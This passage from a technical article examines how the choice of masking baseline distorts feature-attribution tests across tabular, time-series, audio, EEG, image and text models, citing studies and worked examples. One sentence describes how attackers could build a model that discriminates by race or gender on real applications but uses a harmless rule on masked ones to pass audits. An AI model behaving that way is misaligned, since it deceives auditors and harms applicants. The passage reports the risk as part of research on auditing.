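Many inputs can satisfy this, so they add a second condition, which they call fairness. Each feature should sit equally far along its own distribution in the direction that raises the output. For a single-layer model with weights θⱼ, the candidates are

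xⱼ = the p-quantile of feature j if θⱼ > 0, and the (1 − p)-quantile otherwise,

with the same p for every feature. Take a credit model in which income raises the score and debt lowers it. At p = 0.3, the candidate has an income at the 30th percentile and debt at the 70th. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves the output continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so at some point it must pass through α. For deeper networks, they apply the same search to each unit, working backwards from the output, and end up with several baselines that they use together.

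They tested this on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit-card customers, with α = 0.5. One measure was the absolute logit, |ln(p/(1 − p))|, where p is now the predicted probability. It is 2.9 at a probability of 0.95 and 0 at 0.5. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline brought it steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. This result was nearly guaranteed, because they chose that baseline to give an output of 0.5.

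The second measure, which is more informative, replaces the top-ranked features with their averages, retrains the model and checks how much performance falls. On the synthetic data, baselines drawn from the data itself did best, followed by zero and the neutral baseline. On the credit data the neutral baseline did best, although the researchers used a sample of only about 300 of the 29,351 records to keep the computation manageable. They conclude that the neutral baseline and the one drawn from the data rank features about equally well. The computation needed to find the neutral baseline also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

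This doesn't solve the cough example either. The proof that a neutral baseline exists requires every feature to have a continuous distribution, which rules out yes/no symptoms. The sore-throat model has only eight possible patients, and none of them gets a probability of 0.5, so none can serve as a neutral baseline. When a neutral baseline does exist, a feature equal to its baseline value still gets zero credit, but that zero is easier to interpret because it means the applicant is no different from a borderline case on that feature.

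### Time series: when zero looks like one of the classes

Setting inputs to zero can mislead even when their original values are far from zero. If a model responds to a stretch of zeros as it does to a typical example of class A, zeroing any part of a class A series will not lower the series' class A score.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect in four datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. FordA and FordB contain engine noise, Wafer contains sensor readings from chip manufacturing, and ElectricDevices records household electricity use. ElectricDevices has seven classes and the others have two. The archive normalises the series to an average of zero, so zero is the mean. The researchers trained two kinds of network, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset.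 Test accuracy was above 99% on Wafer, about 94–95% on FordA, 80–85% on FordB and 70–72% on ElectricDevices.

They computed attributions for 300 series per class with five methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which average gradients over noisy or sampled inputs, and feature occlusion. They then replaced time points in steps of 2% of the series, up to 50%, in both most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first order. The replacement was one of six:

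- zero
- the average of the preceding stretch of the series
- Gaussian noise with the mean and spread of the series
- uniform noise within the range of the series
- the same value with its sign flipped
- the maximum of the series minus the value

They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2.

Their measure, the degradation score, is the average gap between the two curves:

DS = (1/m) · Σ (pᵢ, least relevant first − pᵢ, most relevant first), for i = 1 to m,

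where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the class after step i, and m is the number of steps. It runs from −1 to 1. Higher is better, and a ranking no better than random gives about 0.

An average over all the series can hide a class in which the test does not work. If a method scores 1 in one class and 0 in the other, the average of 0.5 looks respectable. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

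DS_c = average DS − α · ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|,

where DS₁ and DS₀ are the averages within each class. They set α to 1, so the method in this example scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs. For two classes of equal size and α = 1, the adjusted score is just the lower of the two class scores, because (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 = min(a, b). That makes it possible to recover both class scores from the published averages. These are the results for feature occlusion with zero as the replacement:

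| Dataset | Network | Average DS | Lower class | Higher class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | ResNet | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.250 |
| FordA | InceptionTime | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 | 0.412 |
| FordB | ResNet | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| FordB | InceptionTime | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Wafer | ResNet | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| Wafer | InceptionTime | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 | 0.524 |

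In all six cases, one class produces nearly the whole score. The other attribution methods show a similar pattern. For InceptionTime on FordA, Integrated Gradients scores about 0.35 and plain gradients about −0.20 in one class, while both score about 0 in the other, so the test separates good rankings from bad ones in only one class. The gap is smaller on ElectricDevices, where two classes differ on average by 0.09 for ResNet and 0.21 for InceptionTime, although averaging over 21 pairs may hide larger gaps.

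Baer and colleagues suggest that the classifiers have learned to associate certain values with certain classes. For example, a model might call a series "faulty" if it contains a spike and "normal" if it doesn't. Setting the spike to zero removes the evidence for a fault, so the probability of "faulty" drops sharply. The evidence for "normal" is the absence of a spike, which zeroing can't remove. This is the same problem as in the cough example, but over a whole series. Zeroing any part of a normal series makes it flatter and, if anything, makes the model more confident that it is normal. Both orders of removal then give the same high curve, so the degradation score is about 0 even for a perfect attribution.

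The experiments with other constants fit this explanation. For InceptionTime on FordB with feature occlusion, the class-adjusted score is −0.08 when the replacement is −1, 0.02 when it is 0 and 0.04 when it is 0.5. A negative score means that in at least one class, removing the points ranked least important did more damage than removing those ranked most important. On Wafer, the same network and attribution method have an average score of 0.28 with zeros and −0.20 with Gaussian noise. Because the attributions were identical in both tests, the replacement alone changed the result from good to worse than random.

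The zeros may not cause the whole gap. Attribution methods may really be worse at explaining some classes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) reports differences between classes even when attributions are scored against known true features. The original study also covers only four datasets and two architectures. Still, the average alone is clearly not enough, particularly with unbalanced data. About 89% of Wafer's test series belong to one class, so if InceptionTime's class scores in the table held for the whole test set, its average would be about 0.48 or 0.07, depending on which class responds to zeros.

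### Silence in audio and flat lines in EEG

Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* that setting parts of an audio classifier's input to zero can make quiet passages louder instead of silencing them. Most audio classifiers take a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in each frequency band at each moment, usually on a logarithmic scale. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a quiet cell with an energy of 0.01 has a value of −2, and a value of 0 means an energy of 1, so setting that cell to zero makes it 100 times as energetic.

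One study examined a network that detects singing, using a method that splits a short excerpt into ten segments, replaces random combinations of them and works out which segments matter most. To check the method's answers, the researchers built excerpts with singing in exactly three segments and kept the 656 in which the network detected it. The method's top three segments matched the true ones completely in 34% of excerpts when the replacement was the excerpt's average value, 24% with zero, 18% with noise and 7% with the excerpt's minimum value, which is the closest of these to silence. Requiring a perfect match exaggerates the differences, though. When the replacement was the average, zero or noise, the method found at least two of the three segments in 80–84% of excerpts.

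A tester can produce true silence by setting the energy to zero before taking the logarithm. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, did this with three classifiers trained on AudioSet, a collection of sound clips with 527 labels, including "Silence". When they zeroed an entire clip, two classifiers gave "Silence" as the most likely label, with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.33. The third gave "Music", at 0.19. Zero was therefore evidence for a particular class in all three, and the class depended on the model. The other fills weren't neutral either. Noise made "White noise" or "Static" the most common top label, and average values often produced "Mains hum" or "Sine wave".

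Researchers who work with EEG, recordings of electrical activity in the brain, make a similar argument for a flat signal. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection, describes a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients as "complete signal absence" and compares it with a Gaussian noise baseline. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026) also defends zero as a physiologically neutral reference, on the grounds that a flat line means no neural activity. But it adds that after normalisation, zero is the person's mean EEG level, not a true absence of signal.

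A flat line can also resemble one class more than another. Large, slow waves characterize deep sleep, so flattening part of a deep-sleep recording removes evidence for that stage and may add evidence for a lighter one. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives no credit to the points where an EEG wave crosses its average, which happens twice per cycle. A 10 Hz rhythm therefore produces a heatmap that drops to zero 20 times a second, even if the model uses the whole wave.

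## How much of an accuracy drop does the mask itself cause?

In the examples so far, zeros misled because they resembled something familiar, such as blank paper, silence or a normal engine. A masked input can also be out-of-distribution, which can change the output for reasons that have little to do with the removed content.

### One drop, two causes

Suppose an image classifier is right on 80% of photographs, and on 50% after a tester blacks out the fifth of each photograph with the highest attributions. The model has lost information, but it is also reacting to a picture with black holes in it. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, write the result as a sum:

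measured drop = drop from lost information + drop from the mask.

The tester measures only the total drop in accuracy. Lost information may account for all 30 points, or for 5 of them with the mask causing the other 25, and the accuracy is 50% either way. Measuring at more points along the deletion curve doesn't help, because each new point adds one measurement but two unknowns, the drop from lost information and the drop from the mask. The shape of the curve doesn't separate the two either, because almost any ranking produces a steep early fall if black patches disrupt the model's predictions.

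The mask can also make the accuracy drop smaller than the lost information alone would cause. If black squares push a classifier towards "crossword puzzle", it may still label a photograph of a real crossword correctly after the tester has removed most of the evidence for that label.

### Mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied these reactions to the mask by comparing two networks of similar size that they trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture. ViT-S (22 million) is a small vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another.

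They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation images into a 14 × 14 grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches and removed the patches step by step, either in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. They painted removed patches black for the ResNet and left them out of the input for the transformer. A patch's salience was its average value in a heatmap from a standard ResNet-50, so both networks lost the same patches in the same order.

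Before masking, the ResNet's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the ImageNet classes. After the researchers blacked out random patches, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. The transformer's predictions stayed spread out.

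In one example, the ResNet correctly classified the full photograph of a flatworm but labelled the masked versions as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer's labels were "flatworm" or "sea slug".

The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. These patches tend to be background, so removing them should lose little useful information, though it may lose some. Salience is only a rough guide to relevance, and a network can use the background, for example by recognising a car partly from the road. But the transformer kept most of its predictions without the same patches, so the remaining patches usually contained enough information to identify the object.

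For the images whose predictions had changed, Jain and colleagues then measured how close in meaning the new label was to the old one, using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. A model that has only lost detail should confuse a flatworm with a sea slug, or one breed of dog with another. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely irrelevant to the picture, while the transformer's were still related to the old ones.

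In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that blacking out random patches reduced ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most salient ones. Lost information can't explain this, because the random patches should contain less of what identifies the object. Their explanation is that the most salient patches lie next to each other and form one dark blob, whereas random patches are scattered and look like a maze or a crossword. The drop caused by the mask therefore depends on its shape as well as its area.

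They also developed a way to run a convolutional network on only the unmasked part of an image. With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet when half of each image's patches were removed at random. The network could evidently still recognise most objects from half an image when the gaps weren't filled with black.

Jain and colleagues also found the skew in four other convolutional networks, including one trained to resist adversarial attacks, and with several fills other than black: the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Very large patches and blur both reduced the effect. However, blur leaves some of the content in place, and the researchers could still roughly recognise pictures they had blurred completely.

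They also tried a practical use of masking, removing people from photographs. They masked the people in 21,634 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection in which each picture can have several labels. The ResNet's predictions about the other objects then changed more often than the transformer's did. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since a person holding a racket makes a tennis ball more likely, but that applies to both networks.

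### Why a transformer can leave a patch out

A ResNet's convolutional filters need a number at every position they cover, so its input image can't have missing pixels. A vision transformer can leave out patches after its first step, which turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, where each token collects information from the others as a weighted average. This average can be taken over any number of tokens, so the layers can process 98 tokens instead of 196.

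To drop tokens, the tester lets the model convert all the patches into tokens, deletes the tokens for the removed patches and passes on the rest with their original positions. Suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three others. If the tester drops the first of the three, the remaining weights become 0.6 and 0.4, because attention weights always add up to one. Dropping tokens therefore doesn't shrink the total the way zeroing half the inputs to a weighted sum does.

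If the tester paints the patch black instead, the patch still becomes a token with a position and usually some non-zero content. The other tokens can attend to it, so the black square can affect the prediction.

Dropping tokens avoids having to choose a fill colour, but a picture with missing tokens is still unusual for a network trained on complete ones. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could in principle still detect the outline of the gap. Testers can only drop whole patches, so when Jain and colleagues removed irregular regions, they dropped every token a region touched and removed slightly more of the picture than they intended.

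Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S, as they had for the ResNet. The transformer still did much better than the ResNet on all three measures: the spread of predicted classes, the share of unchanged predictions and the similarity of the new labels. Dropping tokens improved its results further. The transformer's robustness to blacked-out pixels fits earlier experiments that Balasubramanian and Feizi cite, in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the picture blacked out at random. The main comparison in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* therefore mixes the effects of changing the architecture and changing the removal method.

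Dropping tokens has since become a practical tool. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses it for this reason. The paper gives examples of partly masked photographs that transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped, while ResNet-50 picks plausible but wrong classes.

### When random explanations do as well as real ones

Jain and colleagues tested what this bias does to LIME, a popular attribution method. LIME switches off random combinations of patches (1,000 combinations in this case) and records the model's score for the original class each time. It then fits a linear model to predict the score from the set of patches present. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its attribution.

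Their first experiment with LIME tested how consistent its explanations were across eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its lowest or highest value. They compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 patches share 10, the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. Two random lists of 20 from 196 patches share about two on average, which gives about 0.05.

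On the ResNet, explanations made with different colours agreed hardly more than random lists did, so a user who switched from black to white would get a largely different explanation of the same prediction. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour. This agreement shows that the explanations are stable but doesn't show whether they are faithful.

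Their second experiment was a deletion test. For each network, they removed the top-ranked patches according to four explanations and counted how many predictions survived:

- the network's own LIME explanation
- the explanation from a network with the same architecture but a different random seed
- the explanation from the other architecture
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four explanations changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the transformer, the model's own explanation changed predictions fastest, followed by the one from the other seed. The ResNet's explanation and the random one had little effect.

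The ResNet result could mean that LIME's explanations were bad, or that they were good and the deletion test was too crude to show it. Jain and colleagues blame the test, because the mask influenced the predictions more than the importance of the patches did. But LIME had also used masked pictures to compute the explanations, so the mask could have damaged both the explanations and the test. When they retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out, a procedure known as ROAR, its own explanation did beat the others. This suggests that unfamiliarity with black patches was the cause, but it doesn't show whether the explanations, the test or both were affected, because the retrained network also produced new explanations.

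### Measuring the skew

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example of the same problem. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" after they zeroed patches that did not contain the tumour, turning them black. Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. Blackening patches can therefore bias a transformer's predictions too.

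To measure the skew, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If p_c is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs, the bias is

missingness bias = Σ q_c · ln(q_c / p_c), summed over the classes.

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the masked frequencies from the clean ones. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. In this definition, the tester removes each feature independently with a fixed probability, so the mask doesn't target any particular content.

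Take 100 scans, of which the model labels 50 "healthy" and 50 "tumour". After masking, it labels 80 "healthy" and 20 "tumour". The bias is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

If every masked scan were classified as "healthy", it would be ln 2 (about 0.693), the maximum for two classes that are equally frequent without masking.

Sridhar and colleagues credit this approach to Jain and colleagues, who instead reported the entropy of the masked predictions, H = −Σ q_c · ln q_c. Entropy is higher when predictions are spread more evenly across classes. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, the KL divergence equals ln K − H, so the two measures contain the same information. In the example, H = 0.500 and the KL divergence is ln 2 − 0.500 = 0.193. The two can give conflicting results when the clean frequencies are uneven. The KL divergence also becomes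 infinite if the model assigns a masked input to a class it never predicted on clean inputs, which is a practical risk with 1,000 classes and a small sample.

Both measures use only totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel out:

| Clean predictions (healthy / tumour) | Masked predictions | KL divergence | Scans whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 | 0.19 | at least 30 |
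| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50, with 25 switched each way | 0 | 50 |
| 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 0.36 | 30 |

In the second row, half the labels have changed, but the measured bias is zero. A tester who reports only the KL divergence would conclude the mask is harmless.

The third row shows the opposite error. Suppose the mask hides the whole scan and 70% of patients are healthy. With no information, a sensible classifier should predict "healthy" every time. Its measured bias is 0.36, although the change comes entirely from lost information. A positive KL divergence is therefore better evidence of a mask effect when the masked region is small or irrelevant, as it was in the brain scan.

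Jain and colleagues counted changed labels for individual inputs. This count includes the switches in the second row, but it also includes changes caused by lost information.

### Using a second curve to limit the mask's share

Brocki and Chung estimate an upper limit on the mask's share of the accuracy drop. They remove pixels in two separate tests, most relevant first and least relevant first, and take the area above each accuracy curve up to a given fraction of removed pixels. These areas are F and U, respectively. The lowest-ranked pixels should contain little information, so U should consist mostly of the mask's effect. If losing information never improves accuracy, the mask's effect in the least-relevant-first test can't be larger than U.

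That limit would carry over directly to F if the mask's effect depended only on the number of pixels removed. But top-ranked pixels tend to cluster on the object and bottom-ranked ones surround it, and shape matters. Brocki and Chung therefore repeat both tests with masks taken from other images, which they also shift sideways and up or down by 10 to 100 pixels. These masks have typical shapes but no connection with the content they cover, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information. Any remaining difference between the two areas, F′ − U′, should come from the shape. The limit is

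mask's share of F ≤ U + max(F′ − U′, 0).

They applied this to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using blur to remove pixels. These are the results up to 40% of pixels, with all areas multiplied by 100:

| Ranking | F | Largest possible share of the mask | Range for lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3–17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8–16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2–14.8 |
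| Plain gradients | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9–12.6 |
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1–8.1 |

Only the top two ranges overlap, so the rest of the ranking holds whatever the mask's exact share of the drop is. A deletion test on a ResNet can therefore separate good rankings from random ones, which helps balance the LIME results. The mask could account for more than a third of the drop under random removal but only about 6% under SmoothGrad, which fits the finding that scattered masks do more damage than compact ones.

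The reassurance applies to blur, though, which Jain and colleagues found caused less bias than other fills. With black patches, U would be too large for the limit to be useful, because their ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least salient patches first. The method also assumes that losing information never helps, which is false when the removed pixels count as evidence against the correct class.

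### Removing words from text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that masked inputs are a problem for text as well as images. A text with most of its words missing or replaced by special tokens is unlike the complete sentences the model learned to classify.

Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" if it communicates something other than what people take it to mean. Someone who reads that the word "dreadful" was important to a prediction will assume that the model learned from its training data to treat "dreadful" as evidence. They will not expect the attribution to depend on the model's random starting weights or on its prior, the tendencies that its designers' choices gave it before training.

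They illustrate this with BERT, a language model, trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove a word, the tester replaces it with BERT's MASK token. Each input is one word, so every masked input is the same single MASK token. The classifier was never trained on whether MASK is positive or negative, but its output for MASK is used to compute every attribution.

Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different random seeds, both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives MASK a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.90. The drop for "good" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second. The drops differ only because the copies assign different probabilities to MASK, an input that neither learned to classify.

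To see how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. They used ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, in five ways:

- blocking the model's attention to the token
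- replacing it with the MASK token
- deleting it and closing the gap
- setting its embedding to zeros
- averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words

Blocking attention and using MASK preserved accuracy best. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with MASK. Both methods removed the same proportion of tokens at random, so lost information can't explain the gap. Where the gap was largest, the zeros themselves therefore caused about 10 points of the drop, and possibly more, because MASK may also distort predictions.

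Deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on film reviews. The two methods differ only in that deletion changes the positions of the remaining words. Dropping tokens in a vision transformer leaves the other positions unchanged, so it is closer to blocking attention. Averaging over plausible words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, but the comparison is unfair to averaging because it was so slow that the researchers used only one random mask per text. For the other four methods, they took a majority vote over ten.

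To fix this, they added a copy of each training text with most of its words randomly removed and kept the original label. This improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

Retraining also affected scores for explanations. One of these scores, comprehensiveness, is how much the model's confidence falls when the tester removes the words an explanation selects, so higher is better. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the researchers tried many random selections of words and kept the one with the highest score. These highest scores averaged 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some set of words whose removal sends the confidence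 to an extreme.

A second score, sufficiency, is the fall in confidence when the tester keeps only the selected words, so lower is better. On SNLI, the same kind of search scored −1.5 with ordinary models, meaning they were slightly more confident about fragments than about whole texts. The search scored 15.4 with the retrained models.

Retraining produces different models, so these gaps don't directly measure the mask's effect on the originals. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that their remedy removes the influence of the random seed, and they leave measuring that influence to later work.

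### Isn't the behaviour on masked inputs real?

The ResNet labelled a half-blackened flatworm as a crossword puzzle. One could reasonably object that this is a fact about the network, and that calling part of it an artefact only excuses the network's mistakes. Hase and colleagues accept much of this. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", because the tester replaced the features and the prediction changed. Asking what the model would have done if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

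The objection holds when the question is about masked inputs themselves. A hospital whose scanner sometimes loses strips of an image needs to know how the classifier responds to black strips, so the whole accuracy drop is the right measure. The same is true for a company that runs a document classifier on pages with blacked-out names, or a security team that expects someone to stick black tape on a road sign. The mask's effect is part of what they want to measure, provided the test uses the kind of mask they will see in practice.

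Zeroing part of an input can mislead when the question is about how the model processed the complete input. A doctor who asks which part of a scan led to the diagnosis "tumour" wants to know how the model processed that scan, which had no black patches. If zeroing a corner changes the prediction to "healthy", the doctor may conclude that the model relied on the corner. But the same change could occur if the model had based its diagnosis on a tumour elsewhere in the scan and the black patch itself altered the prediction.

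Sridhar and colleagues note that attackers can exploit unreliable responses to masked inputs to build models that hide their use of race or gender. Such a model could discriminate on real applications but use a harmless rule on masked ones. An auditor who tested it with masked applications would correctly measure its responses to them and still clear it.

A comparison between two regions of the same picture can hold even if the mask itself lowers accuracy. If the mask lowers accuracy by 10 points wherever the tester puts it, subtracting that effect turns drops of 25 and 15 points into 15 and 5, and the first region still matters more. The order is in doubt only if the mask's effect differs between the regions by more than the measured gap. This is less likely with two square patches of the same size than with a compact patch and scattered single pixels, which leave very different shapes in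 the picture.

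## Can the baseline decide which explanation method wins?

Changing the baseline can change which explanation method ranks first. One reason is that masked inputs can differ from the model's training data, but a deletion test's result can reverse even on a linear model, where a given change in a feature has the same effect on the output for every input.

Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (0.5, 3), which gives an output of 4. Across the whole dataset, x₁ averages −0.5 and x₂ averages 2.9. Plain gradients score each feature by its weight, which gives 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Gradient × input multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which gives 1 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. A deletion test compares the two methods:

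| Method | Removed first | Outputs with zero | Area | Outputs with the mean | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | x₁ | 4, 3, 0 | 2.50 | 4, 2, 1.9 | 2.48 |
| Gradient × input | x₂ | 4, 1, 0 | 1.50 | 4, 3.9, 1.9 | 3.43 |

A lower area is better, so gradient × input wins when the baseline is zero, and plain gradients win when it is the mean. x₂ is far from zero but close to its mean, so zeroing it lowers the output by 3, while replacing it with the mean lowers the output by only 0.1.

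### The ranking that each baseline rewards

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, work out which ranking wins when a model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Replacing feature j with its baseline value x′ⱼ then lowers the output by a fixed amount, Δⱼ, whatever the tester has done to the other features. For a weighted sum,

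Δⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

After k removals, the output has fallen by the sum of the removed features' Δ values. Removing features from largest Δ to smallest therefore gives the lowest possible curve at every step.

The tester sets these amounts by choosing the baseline x′, which determines in advance which ranking will win. No method can beat occlusion with the same baseline, because occlusion's attributions are the Δs. In an additive model, the Shapley values for that baseline also equal the Δs.

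The same ranking wins if the model passes the sum through an increasing function, as logistic regression does, because a lower sum still gives a lower output. That ranking can lose when features interact. Hama and colleagues show that ranking by Shapley values isn't always best in that case, so the winner is harder to predict from the baseline alone.

They call the choice of baseline a "policy" that depends on the purpose of the test, rather than concluding that one baseline must be right. Their example is an adversarial image, which differs from the original in only a few pixels but gets a very different classification. If the tester deletes pixels by replacing them with those of the adversarial image, a few pixels explain the whole change. If the tester inserts pixels into a blurred background, many pixels may matter. Both results are correct, because the first explains why the model didn't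 choose the adversarial image's class and the second explains how it recognises the object.

### Two proofs, one of them with the wrong sign

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) offers two propositions about which attribution methods are best for a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b.

Their first proposition is that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all get the best possible deletion score when the baseline is zero. This is correct. Zeroing feature i takes wᵢxᵢ off the output, and all four methods rank features by that product. RISE is the least obvious case. If its random masks keep each pixel half the time, the average output over the masks that keep pixel i is

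b + ½ Σ wⱼxⱼ + ½ wᵢxᵢ.

Only the last term differs from pixel to pixel, so the ranking is the same as for gradient × input.

The other proposition is that plain gradients (called saliency in the paper) and SmoothGrad are best when the tester perturbs each feature by adding uniform noise between 0 and 1. Both methods return the weights wᵢ in a linear model. But the noise averages ½, so adding it to feature i changes the output by +½wᵢ on average, which raises the output when the weight is positive. To lower the output fastest, the tester has to start with the features that have the lowest weights. Both methods rank the highest weights first, so they get the worst possible score instead of the best.

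In the two-feature model, for example, adding ½ to x₁ raises the output by 1, and adding ½ to x₂ raises it by 0.5. Plain gradients rank x₁ first, which gives the curve 4, 5, 5.5. The opposite order gives 4, 4.5, 5.5, which has less area under it.

The mistake is in the proofs in the paper's appendix. In the proof for zero, Picard and colleagues leave out the minus sign produced by subtracting wᵢxᵢ, but still reach the correct order, with the largest products first. They end the proof for noise with the same step, but that calculation has no minus sign, so the order comes out backwards. The proposition would be true for noise between −1 and 0. If the noise averages zero, the average output of a linear model doesn't change, so every ranking ties.

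The noise in the proposition also differs from the noise in their experiments, where they replace the removed region with uniform noise instead of adding noise to the original values. In a linear model, this replacement has the same average effect as filling the region with 0.5, so the best ranking orders inputs by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5).

The broader conclusion still holds after this correction. The best ranking orders features by wᵢxᵢ when removed inputs are set to zero, by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) when they are replaced with noise, and by −wᵢ when noise is added to them. These rules can put the same features in quite different orders, so no method that gives a single ranking can be best under all three.

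### Eleven baselines on real networks

Picard and colleagues then tested whether the baseline matters as much in deep networks. They ran deletion tests on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 validation images. Their 11 baselines were:

- one colour: zero, the average or median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, or a random colour
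- uniform or Gaussian noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- the image with either the strengths or the positions of its wave patterns scrambled

The ranking of the methods changed markedly with the baseline. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer in a smaller test with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations.

In language models, too, the result depends on how the tester removes the text. *ICE* (2026) reports that measured faithfulness differed by up to 44 percentage points between removal methods. In 18 of its 56 English tests that deleted words, the attributions did worse than random ones.

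A change in ranking doesn't always mean that the baseline has changed a clear winner, however, because almost any change in the test can reorder methods that are nearly tied. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared heatmaps for detectors of AI-made images, and found that switching the fill from blur to the average of each colour channel reordered the methods. But the test couldn't reliably distinguish the methods with either fill, and one of them beat a random heatmap on only 53 of 120 images. Picard and colleagues mainly present ranks, which don't show how large a lead is, so some of the instability they found may come from near-ties.

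### Why insertion looks more stable

Picard and colleagues compared the 11 baselines on the ResNet, using 14,000 explanations, and found that changing the baseline affected insertion rankings much less than deletion rankings. This is surprising because the same methods are best in both tests for linear models, so insertion rankings should depend on the baseline just as much.

They suggest that the stability comes from a flaw in the test. They measure how unfamiliar a masked image is by the distance between its internal representation in the network and that of the nearest training image. By this measure, about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score comes from a few steps in which the images are still close to real photographs.

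The shape of the curves helps explain the difference. Most of the area under a good deletion curve comes from the start, when the picture is nearly intact, but much of the area under a good insertion curve comes while a large part of the picture is still set to the baseline.

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion therefore favours whichever method gets the network out of this unfamiliar range in the fewest steps. The same methods may do that well whatever the baseline, which would produce a stable ranking without showing which method is most faithful. This is plausible, but they don't test it separately, for example by repeating the insertion test on a network trained with masked images. Insertion rankings were also less stable across baselines on the vision transformer than on the ResNet.

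### Can combining both removal orders fix the ranking?

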